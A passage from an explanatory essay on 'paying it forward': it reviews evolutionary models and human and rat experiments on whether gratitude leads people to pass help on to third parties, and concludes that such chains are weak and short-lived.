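As in the networks without reputation, upstream reciprocators do best with few neighbours. Reciprocators in a cluster keep one another grateful, but each tie to a defector takes help out of the cluster. When each player has two neighbours, the network is a ring, and a cluster touches defectors only at its two ends. This works well if clusters last, but they soon break up when the whole population turns over at once. Three neighbours then give helpers a better chance of finding one another again.

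To check this explanation, Dubey and Chakraborty divided the average size of upstream clusters by the number of ties between upstream reciprocators and defectors. Without downstream reciprocators, this ratio was highest at exactly the number of neighbours where upstream reciprocity peaked. The explanation is less convincing when downstream reciprocators are included. A longer formula that also counted downstream clusters gave the correct peak in the first scheme, but in the second it put the peak at about nine neighbours instead of five. For the third scheme they went back to the simple ratio, which fitted.

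The clean slate matters because it restarts chains of help. Everyone begins a generation grateful, so an upstream reciprocator helps others before anyone has helped her. This earns her a good reputation, so downstream reciprocators help her, which keeps her grateful. In large, fully connected populations under the second scheme, upstream reciprocators outnumber downstream ones. Downstream reciprocators limit the number of defectors by refusing to help them but lose their own good reputations as a result, while upstream reciprocators keep theirs by helping everybody.

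When only newcomers get a clean slate, one refusal can leave an upstream reciprocator ungrateful for a long time. She then refuses others, gets a bad reputation, and receives no more help from downstream reciprocators than a defector does. In large populations downstream reciprocators take over, but help becomes rarer as the population grows.

Without downstream reciprocators, this third scheme has more upstream reciprocators than the other two. When each individual has three neighbours, they even outnumber defectors. But in dense networks hardly anyone helps, because most upstream reciprocators are stuck in the ungrateful state. In that state they behave just like defectors, so selection hardly acts against them. The number of upstream reciprocators is therefore a poor measure of how much they help.

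Dubey and Chakraborty compared populations with and without downstream reciprocators, and found that downstream reciprocators raised the level of cooperation under all three schemes. It is less clear whether upstream reciprocators also raise it, because the paper never tested a population of only downstream reciprocators and defectors.

### One player, two rules

A person can also follow both rules. In *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2023) studied players who check the other person's record only if nobody helped them in the last round. If somebody helped Cara, she helps whoever comes next, even a defector, but otherwise she helps only someone with a good record. When a defector ends a chain, Cara can therefore start another by helping a player with a good record, without having received help first.

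The population is large and everyone meets strangers, once as giver and once as recipient in each round. In the first version of the model, those who help have a good name and those who refuse have a bad one. Integrated reciprocators, as Sasaki and colleagues call players like Cara, can then coexist with defectors, and their share of the population is

(b − 2c)/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is one half. Players help at one in four opportunities, and everyone earns 0.5 points per round. If integrated reciprocators fall below about 38 per cent, help dies out, so b must exceed about 2.6 times c for this mixture to last.

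The mixture can also include unconditional helpers. All three types earn the same at certain shares, but if chance moves the population away from those shares, nothing brings it back. Integrated reciprocators have no lasting advantage over unconditional helpers here because they lose their good reputations when they refuse to help defectors. In the long run, random changes lead the population to universal defection.

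The second version uses a more forgiving rule for reputations. A player who has just received help gets a good name by helping and a bad one by refusing. If she has received no help, her name stays the same whatever she does. Cara can now refuse a defector without losing her good name. The mixture has the same share of integrated reciprocators as before. If nobody makes mistakes, the population reaches this mixture from any starting point that includes both them and defectors. The only requirement is b > 2c. The next table shows how each type does in this mixture when b = 3 and c = 1, including types that arrive as lone newcomers.

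| Player | Acts received per round | Acts given per round | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated reciprocator | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Defector | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lone unconditional helper | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lone downstream reciprocator | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Lone upstream reciprocator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unconditional helpers do badly because they help defectors even when they have received no help themselves. Downstream reciprocators lose their good names when they receive help and then refuse to help a defector. Upstream reciprocators do best because they receive rewards without rewarding anyone else. They keep a good name by passing on the help they receive, and when they receive none, they can do nothing without losing it.

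Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that upstream reciprocators can invade, and suggest a rule that gives them a bad reputation. Pure upstream reciprocators here live off rewards from other players, and without such a rule they would replace those players.

The upstream half of the integrated rule is also a net loss on its own. While integrated reciprocators are rare, they help twice for each time they are helped, once to pass the favour on, nearly always to a defector, and once to reward someone with a good reputation, so b has to exceed 2c. If they only rewarded players with good reputations, and kept their own when they refused defectors, they would help once for each time they were helped. Any b above c would then be enough, and they would replace the defectors completely. Passing help on survives in this model because players lose their good reputation if they don't do it.

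The journal version, *The Evolution of Cooperation and Diversity under Integrated Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), considers a slightly more generous rule, under which players also earn a good reputation by helping when they haven't been helped. If nobody makes mistakes, this rule leads to the same outcome. With mistakes, the mixture can still last under either rule, but a few integrated reciprocators can no longer spread among defectors.

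Both versions of the paper also consider the case where different people practise upstream and downstream reciprocity. Adding upstream reciprocators to a population of downstream reciprocators, unconditional helpers and defectors does nothing to stabilise cooperation, and random shocks eventually lead to universal defection. Dubey and Chakraborty found a more lasting coexistence of separate types in their infinite population, but they fixed the levels of gratitude and reputation in advance, whereas in this paper both result from what players do.

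### From pairs to groups

In their later paper on group games, Sasaki and colleagues let integrated reciprocators help several people at once. A player who received help in the last round splits the benefit b among everyone else in her new group. If she received no help, she splits it only among those with a good reputation, and gives nothing if there are none.

Integrated reciprocators can again coexist with defectors only if b > 2c, whatever the group size. When the two are in balance, the probability that a player has no integrated reciprocators among its companions is c/(b − c), which is one half when b = 3 and c = 1. A larger group reaches that probability with a smaller share of integrated reciprocators.

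| Group size | Share of integrated reciprocators | Points everyone earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.05 |

Cooperation thus survives in large groups, but hardly anyone cooperates. Sasaki and colleagues present the model as an explanation of why cooperators and defectors coexist, and don't claim to have found a way to reach full cooperation.

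They also make the reputation rule stricter. To keep a good name, a player must help everyone after receiving help, and help good players and refuse bad ones after receiving none. An upstream reciprocator who refuses a good player because nobody helped her now gets a bad name, which removes the advantage she had in pairs. Unconditional helpers get a bad name for helping defectors.

Following both rules takes effort, and Sasaki and colleagues charge integrated reciprocators a cost d for it. The mixture disappears if d exceeds

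(b − 2c)²/[4(b − c)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, this limit is one eighth of a point per round. A smaller cost leaves the mixture stable and even protects it, because other strategies that keep track of people also bear the cost and earn less than defectors. But with such a cost, integrated reciprocators can no longer spread from very small numbers. The limit doesn't depend on group size, but the effort of keeping track of people probably grows with it, so Sasaki and colleagues expect cooperation to collapse in very large groups.

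Under the strict rule, observers must also know whether each player received help in the last round, whom she then helped, and what reputations those people had. Upstream reciprocity on its own needs none of this information, which was its main attraction.

### When all three kinds compete

People who meet repeatedly can also repay one another. Pal and colleagues let direct, downstream and upstream reciprocity evolve together in populations of 50. A strategy in their model consists of five probabilities:

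- y is the chance of thinking well of somebody at first.
- p is the chance of thinking well of somebody after an act of help.
- q is the same chance after a refusal.
- λ is the chance of revising an opinion of someone after seeing how that person treats others.
- γ is the chance of revising an opinion of someone after an experience with a different person.

Players help those they think well of. With λ and γ both at 0, Ann judges Ben only by how he treated her. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, she judges him by his reputation. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, she is an upstream reciprocator and thinks well of Ben because Cara was kind to her.

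Pal and colleagues first allowed only one kind of reciprocity at a time, with b = 5, c = 1 and new strategies appearing rarely. In short games, where each pair had a one-half chance of meeting again, players who went by reputation cooperated 63 per cent of the time and direct reciprocators 13 per cent. In very long games, players who went by reputation cooperated 78 per cent of the time and direct reciprocators 96 per cent. Upstream reciprocators cooperated less than 0.01 per cent of the time in both short and very long games.

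Next, players could choose among all three kinds of reciprocity. In one set of long games where observers made few mistakes, players used direct reciprocity 38 per cent of the time, reputation 32 per cent and upstream reciprocity 30 per cent, but those who used the upstream rule rarely cooperated. When Pal and colleagues removed the upstream option, players cooperated often, through direct reciprocity. Across most of the game lengths and error rates tested, players cooperated less when the upstream rule was available.

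The reason is the drift described earlier, which lets defectors in among players who repay favours. Defection is also hard to remove once established. Suppose everyone follows the upstream rule and defects, and then Ann starts to help. She may make Ben a little more willing to help, but his next partner is probably someone else, so she gets almost nothing back. If Ben judged her by her own acts, he would be more likely to help her in particular. Defection is therefore more stable among upstream reciprocators than among the other two kinds.

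When players try random strategies in about one update in ten, direct reciprocity sustains cooperation. To test how stable this cooperation is, Pal and colleagues started with populations of a single type and counted how many new strategies it took to eliminate that type. Cooperative direct reciprocators lasted longest, and the players who replaced them usually cooperated through direct reciprocity too. This is probably because frequent experiments keep producing defectors, and direct reciprocators can refuse to help those defectors without refusing anyone else. When experiments were much rarer or much more frequent, players used the three kinds of reciprocity about equally.

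Pal and colleagues looked for the stable mixture of integrated reciprocators and defectors but didn't find it. They say this is because their players sometimes try random strategies, and some of those strategies use direct reciprocity, which spreads easily in long games. Sasaki and colleagues accept that direct reciprocity may win where people keep meeting, but say their own result applies to large societies of strangers.

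There may also be a simpler reason. Players in the model of Pal and colleagues hold a single opinion of each person, which each new piece of information can replace. An integrated reciprocator needs to know both whether somebody has just helped her and whether the person in front of her has a good reputation. The model's five probabilities don't seem able to express that rule, so we may learn little from the simulations about how it would do against direct reciprocity.

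When experiments are rare in the simulations, upstream reciprocity by itself undermines the cooperation that direct reciprocity builds, and when they are more frequent, direct reciprocity prevails over it. Pal and colleagues conclude that if people nevertheless pass help on, the habit may have evolved separately from the other two kinds of reciprocity, and for reasons other than material gain.

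## Do people and animals keep chains going?

Experimenters have tested whether people and animals pass help on, and for how long. Some arrange for a subject to receive help and then measure how much she helps somebody else. Others have group members take turns deciding whether to help, and observe whether the helping lasts.

A long run of helping doesn't have to be a chain in which each act causes the next. Suppose people help with probability 0.5 if somebody has just helped them and 0.4 if somebody has just refused. Runs of helpers then average two acts. But Ann's favour raises the chance that Ben helps by only 0.1, and the chance that Cara helps by only 0.01. If δ is the difference between the two probabilities, one favour causes on average

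δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

further acts, which is 0.11 here. Most of the help in such a run would have happened anyway. So a good experiment needs a comparison group of people whom nobody has helped.

### A favour, then a stranger

Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno ran the best-known test of this kind in *Gratitude and prosocial behavior* (2006). Some participants received help from a stranger, others watched a funny video with her, and a third group only chatted with her briefly. When she later asked for help with a tedious task, the people she had helped put in more effort than the others. Amusement didn't have the same effect, so a good mood alone can't explain the extra effort.

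In a second study, grateful participants also worked harder for someone they had never met, though they were more willing to help their benefactor. In a third study, the extra help for strangers disappeared once participants became aware of what had caused their gratitude.

The evidence is weaker than the fame of these studies suggests, because an attempt to replicate the first one failed. Peng, Malafosse and colleagues (2019), in *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, repeated that study and added a measure of indebtedness. Participants who had received help did not help their benefactor more than other participants did, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with helping. FORRT's *Gratitude and Prosocial Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2006 work. The replication tested whether people repay a benefactor, so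 it doesn't directly contradict the result about helping strangers, though repayment should be the easier effect to find.

Wormwood, DeSteno and colleagues (2010) found that gratitude made people give more in a game played for money, even when this helped the group at their own expense. Grateful players gave more to strangers as well as to people they knew.

The evidence is weaker for holding a door, the standard everyday example. *What is gratitude research missing?* describes a field study in which a researcher held a door for people, either with some effort or carelessly, and a second researcher then asked them to fill in a survey. For a third group, nobody held the door. Of 120 people, 39 agreed, and the door made no detectable difference, though with only 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In a follow-up, the door-holder dropped a box of pens,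 and people were more likely to come back and help him if he had taken trouble over the door. Saying "thank you" predicted neither kind of help.

*Does Gratitude Enhance Prosociality* (Ma, Tunney and Ferguson, 2017) combined 91 studies with a total of 18,342 participants. The table's last column translates each correlation into an example in which half of the people are grateful and half of all the people help.

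| Kind of helping | Studies | Correlation with gratitude | Share who help: grateful people and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying the benefactor | 51 | 0.44 | 72% and 28% |
| Helping someone who has helped others | 5 | 0.48 | 74% and 26% |
| Help unconnected with reciprocity | 15 | 0.26 | 63% and 37% |
| Passing help on to a third party | 9 | 0.15 | 57% and 43% |

Gratitude is thus only weakly correlated with passing help on. The estimate comes from nine studies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.25. The meta-analysis also combines experiments with questionnaires, so part of each correlation may arise only because helpful people tend to be grateful.

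Even if the link were entirely causal, it would not produce long chains. In the example, δ is about 0.15, so making one person grateful would lead to 0.17 further acts of help. A favour would lead to even fewer, because not every favour makes its recipient grateful.

### Nineteen rats

Experiments with rats can show whether animals pass help on without having learned to from stories or news reports. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) tested 19 females in a cage divided by wire mesh. A rat could pull a stick to move an oat flake within reach of her neighbour on the other side, but she got nothing herself.

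On each of five days in a row, each rat sat next to a partner that pulled for her eight times. She had three different partners over the five days, all unfamiliar. In the comparison treatment, her partners had never learned to pull, and the experimenters gave her the eight flakes after the partner had gone, so she ate the same amount in both treatments. The next day she met another unfamiliar rat and had seven minutes in which she could pull for it. Every rat went through both treatments, in random order.

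After receiving help, the rats pulled at a median rate of 0.86 times a minute, compared with 0.71 after receiving none. This was 21 per cent more, or about six pulls instead of five in the seven minutes. The 17 rats that pulled after both treatments also responded faster, typically pulling 6 seconds after a new flake arrived instead of 24. When alone in the cage, the rats pulled only about twice in the same time, whether or not they had just been helped. So they seem to have been pulling for the other rat, and not simply because being helped had made them keener to pull the stick.

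The effect is real in this sample but small. After receiving forty flakes from other rats, a rat gave a stranger about one flake more than she otherwise would have, at least in a test this short.

The training may also have contributed. Before the experiment, each rat had spent eight weeks taking turns with a littermate, with 35 sessions as giver and 35 as receiver. The rats had therefore learned that pulling and receiving food go together. An untrained rat might not have learned this, or might not apply it to strangers.

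Like people, the rats were more willing to help a benefactor than a stranger. In a follow-up study, a rat was 50.7 per cent more likely to help a partner that had helped her before than to help a stranger after other rats had helped her. Rutte and Taborsky suggest that rats rely on what they know about a particular partner when they can, and otherwise on their general experience. The experiment covers only one link of a chain, since the stranger had no chance to pass help on.

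### Forty-five decisions each

Horita and colleagues tested directly whether passing help on can last. They recruited 131 students at Hokkaido University in Japan and divided them into seven groups of 17 or 19. In each round of the game, a player received 10 yen and either kept it or gave it away. If she gave it away, the next player in line received 20 yen, so the benefit b was twice the cost c. Before deciding, she learned whether the previous player had given to her.

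After a refusal, the line continued because the next player received 10 yen from the experimenters and made her own choice. Each student made up to 45 decisions across five lines that ran at the same time. Players got a new three-letter name for every decision, so they couldn't recognise anyone or repay a gift.

The same students also played a reputation game, in which a player learned whether the person she could give to had just given to somebody else. The last row of the table follows from the rates at which players gave.

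| | Passing-on game | Reputation game |
|---|---|---|
| Players gave, overall | 42% | 62% |
| Players gave after learning of a gift | 42% | 71% |
| Players gave after learning of a refusal | 42% | 47% |
| Average run of gifts | 1.7 | 3.4 |

In the first two rounds of the passing-on game, players who had just received a gift gave more often than those who had just been refused. From the third round on, the difference was not detectable. The odds that a player gave also fell with each round, by about 2 per cent among players who had just been refused and by nearly 4 per cent among those who had just received a gift.

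Over the whole game, then, δ was practically zero. Horita and colleagues found that the runs of gifts almost perfectly matched what they would expect if every player decided independently and gave 42 per cent of the time. Independent decisions would produce three or four gifts in a row now and then, which an observer might mistake for spreading generosity. In the reputation game, by contrast, runs averaged 3.4 gifts, whereas independent decisions would have produced an average of only 2.5.

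Most of the giving in the passing-on game came from people who were inclined to give anyway. One or two months earlier, the students had answered questions about how they would divide money with a stranger. The odds of giving were about 7.5 times as high for those whose answers had been generous, although the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 28. In the chain model's terms, the generous students behaved like spontaneous helpers, not passers-on. In the reputation game, giving did not differ detectably between generous and selfish students.

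The two games also seem to draw on different habits. The students who responded most to receiving a gift in the passing-on game were not the ones who responded most to a good record in the reputation game, although students who gave often in one game tended to give often in the other.

Horita and colleagues explain the difference between the games by saying that building a reputation can be profitable, but by their own averages it wasn't. A gift cost 10 yen and raised the giver's chance of receiving 20 yen from 47 to 71 per cent, which is worth only 4.8 yen. For giving to pay, that chance would have had to rise by more than c/b, or 50 percentage points, instead of about 24. Players may have overestimated the value of a good reputation or simply liked rewarding generous people. The experiment shows that people keep responding to a good record after they have stopped responding to a favour,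 but not that profit is the reason.

The study also doesn't show what people do when gratitude and reputation conflict. For example, Ben might have just received a favour and then meet Cara, who has refused everyone. The students played the games separately, so they never had to choose between the two motives.

Another limitation is that 10 yen was worth about 8 US cents, and the students made up to 90 decisions in about an hour and a half. Few people would feel very grateful for such a small gift, especially after receiving it many times, whereas a man who gets ten louis d'or when he is desperate may remember it for years. Still, the result reconciles much of the earlier evidence, because many of the experiments that found upstream reciprocity asked each person for a single decision, and these students also passed gifts on in their first two decisions.

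### Rings, groups and onlookers

People have kept passing help on for longer in small closed groups. In Ben Greiner and Maria Levati's experiment, players were arranged in rings of three or six, and each gift tripled in value when passed to the next player. Some players kept the same partners, while others played with strangers. The rings achieved mutual cooperation, though group size and strategic thinking also mattered.

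That agrees with the theory of the ring. When gifts triple in value, helping leaves the helper better off if the chance of another round is above 0.58 in a ring of three, or above 0.80 in a ring of six. Horita and colleagues also mention two experiments in which people passed help on through repeated decisions, and both used fixed cycles of three or four players.

When the same people play repeatedly, however, even a selfish player may pass help on in the hope of getting help back later. Stanca makes this objection in *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* to most experiments on indirect reciprocity, including Greiner and Levati's ring experiments. Lasting cooperation in a small ring therefore supports the theory that short loops make helping worthwhile, but it provides little evidence about whether people would pass help on without expecting any in return.

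James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis made the strongest claim for long chains in 2010, when they reported that cooperation spread to people up to three steps away from the original giver. Their data came from public goods games, in which group members can pay into a common pot that grows and is then split equally among the whole group. Players were in groups of four that changed every round. Those who had been in a generous group later contributed more in a group of new people.

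Horita and colleagues suspect that their result differs because their players saw only one other person's decision at a time. In a group of four, each player sees three other people's decisions and can influence three others. Players also learn more quickly how generous the other participants generally are. If Ann contributes more because she now expects others to do so, she is responding to information about the group and need not feel grateful to anyone.

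Milena Tsvetkova and Michael Macy used an online experiment to try to separate the effects of receiving help and seeing others receive it. Receiving help could make people more generous to others, but seeing it could make them less generous, especially if they had received none. People who see plenty of help around them may conclude that nobody needs theirs. Horita and colleagues describe the experiment's evidence that people pass help on as weak. The difference between receiving and seeing help matters for drive-through chains, where a customer who hears that hundreds of people have already paid is both a recipient and an onlooker.

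### Paying for the next man's test

Health researchers have tried to put chains of help to practical use. In *Financing STI testing among men in China*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme much like Franklin's loan. Clinics in four cities offered men a free test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia as a gift from earlier participants. The men could then give any amount towards someone else's test, which normally cost 150 yuan (about 21 dollars).

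Of the 718 men who completed the study's surveys, 676 took the test and 139 gave money. The donors gave an average of 3.88 dollars, for a total of 539 dollars. That would pay for about 26 tests, or roughly 4 per cent of those the men received. If the clinics had paid for 100 tests and then relied on donations, the chain would have funded only about four more.

About 83 per cent of the men agreed that they felt obliged to give back once they learned that others had paid, but only 19 per cent donated. Many said that money was tight or that they would rather spend it on themselves.

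Each additional point on the gratitude scale was associated with about 60 per cent higher odds of donating. But the men's beliefs about who had paid for their test fit the upstream rule less well. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, men who thought the government or another institution had paid had nearly twice the odds of donating as men who knew that earlier participants had paid. Without the adjustment, the two groups hardly differed. Men were also more likely to give if they understood that the money would help future participants. Helping those participants may have mattered more to them than what earlier participants had done for them.

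All the men in the study had been offered the gift, so comparing donors with non-donors can't show whether the gift itself made anyone more generous. Some of the 139 donors might have given to a clinic that asked without offering a gift.

### Does harm travel further than help?

Two experiments give reason to think that people keep chains going. In one, by Umetani and colleagues, participants could take money from a third person after losing some themselves. In the other, by Kurt Gray, Adrian Ward and Michael Norton, as Umetani and colleagues describe it, participants first received all, half or none of 6 dollars from somebody else, then divided another 6 dollars with a new person. Those who had received nothing were greedy in turn, and those who had received half divided their money equally. But those who had received all 6 dollars also gave only half.

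People passed on greed and fairness but not exceptional generosity. Those who received 6 dollars gave the next person no more than those who received 3, so the extra generosity was lost after one step.

In the taking game, people who lost money took about as much from the third person as they had lost. Umetani and colleagues conclude that a chain of generous giving weakens with each step, while a chain of taking does not. But their experiment had only one step, so they extrapolated the rest of the chain.

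The motive may also differ. Someone who has lost 100 yen can recover it by taking 100 yen from somebody else. Losses due to chance had much the same effect as deliberate ones, so participants probably wanted their money back more than they wanted revenge. Someone who has gained 100 yen has no comparable reason to give it away. A chain of taking also only moves a loss from one person to the next. If everyone recovers exactly what they lost, the last person is 100 yen poorer and the rest are where they began, whereas each link in a chain of help produces a net benefit of b − c.

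People may also cooperate less before anyone has harmed them. *Humans reciprocate intentional harm* (2019) mentions evidence that the mere possibility of harm from a third party reduces cooperation.

Refusing to help is a milder kind of harm, and it didn't spread in the Hokkaido experiment. Runs of refusals in the passing-on game averaged about 2.4 decisions, again as long as you would expect if players ignored one another. So the evidence that harm spreads more easily than help is fairly good for taking and for greedy divisions of money, but not for every kind of harm.

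### Why pass help on if it doesn't pay?

Natural selection may have shaped gratitude partly to keep chains of help going. McCullough, Kimeldorf and Cohen, in *An Adaptation for Altruism* (2008), write that people feel grateful when somebody deliberately and voluntarily goes to some trouble for them. The feeling moves them to repay the benefactor and to be generous to others, and their thanks encourage the benefactor to help again. McCullough and colleagues add that evolutionary theories treat gratitude as an adaptation for repaying help and, "perhaps", for passing it on.

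The "perhaps" seems right. If selection had shaped gratitude for helping third parties, they should get a substantial and fairly dependable share of the benefit. But gratitude's correlation with passing help on is only a third of its correlation with repaying it, and in the one long experiment the effect was gone after two rounds. The models add to the doubt, because in them passing help on brings a net loss in most of the settings where people are known to do it.

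The evidence fits better if passing help on is a by-product of feelings that evolved for direct reciprocity. Gratitude would have spread because it makes people repay benefactors who may help them again. It also makes people more helpful to everyone else for a while, and this side effect could persist if it does them little harm or is hard to separate from the urge to repay. Bartlett and DeSteno's third study points in this direction. When people noticed where their warm feeling came from, they stopped acting on it towards strangers, as they might if the feeling had been misdirected.

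Other experiments show that gratitude is closely tied to the benefactor. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Gratitude enhances widespread dynamic cooperation and inter-brain synchronization in females*, divided 83 pairs of women into three groups. In the first, each woman believed that her partner had given her 7 of 10 yuan to make up for bad luck in an earlier round. In the second, a computer gave her the same 7 yuan by chance, and in the third she got an equal share. The pairs then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The grateful pairs cooperated most, and they were more forgiving when they heard that the partner had sometimes defected. Gratitude therefore seems well suited to keeping a useful partner, because it makes people overlook a benefactor's lapses.

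People also care about motives. In a 2025 study, *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, participants were more inclined to return a favour if the helper acted out of kindness than if she had a selfish purpose, although they thought the selfish helper expected more in return. Caring about motives makes sense if gratitude helps people choose whom to keep helping. It is less useful for deciding whether to help Cara, because Ann's motives are no evidence about Cara.

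In the money game of Wormwood and colleagues, gratitude raised giving to strangers as well as to people the participants knew. The by-product account does not easily explain this, because a misdirected feeling should usually have less effect on the wrong person than on the right one. Passing help on is also not always a loss that needs explaining, since in Nowak and Roch's model it benefits the helper when strangers return help often enough.

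People might also pass help on because doing so was useful in the small groups where they or their ancestors lived. In a group of four or five, it makes sense to be helpful after a good experience, because the help may well come back. Someone with this habit would bring it into a laboratory and give it up on finding that no help came back. The Hokkaido students behaved this way. The longer-lasting cooperation in rings of three or four also fits this explanation, and the rats' behaviour does too if a rat treats recent help as a sign that the animals around her are generally helpful.

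Some people may believe that passing help on pays. Umetani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants received money from one player and could give part of it to another. Participants gave more if they believed more strongly that the world is just and good deeds are rewarded. In the taking game, the same kind of belief had partly the opposite effect. Participants with a strong faith in ultimate justice took more from the third person if somebody had deliberately taken all their money, perhaps because they felt entitled to compensation.

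The by-product and small-group accounts both predict that people will pass help on at first and then stop, so the decline in Hokkaido fits both. Testing the students again after a few days' rest might distinguish between the accounts. If their gratitude had only worn off, it should return, and they should again pass on the first gifts they receive. If they had learned that help doesn't come back in this game, they should start the new session no more responsive than they were at the end of the last one.

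Varying who does the first favour would also help. Suppose Ben receives help either from a member of the group he is about to play with or from an outsider who is leaving for good. Both favours could make him equally grateful, but he can learn about the group only from the member's favour. If he is equally generous to Cara in both cases, his feelings are probably the reason. If he helps her more after a favour from a group member, he is probably using that favour to judge what the group is like.
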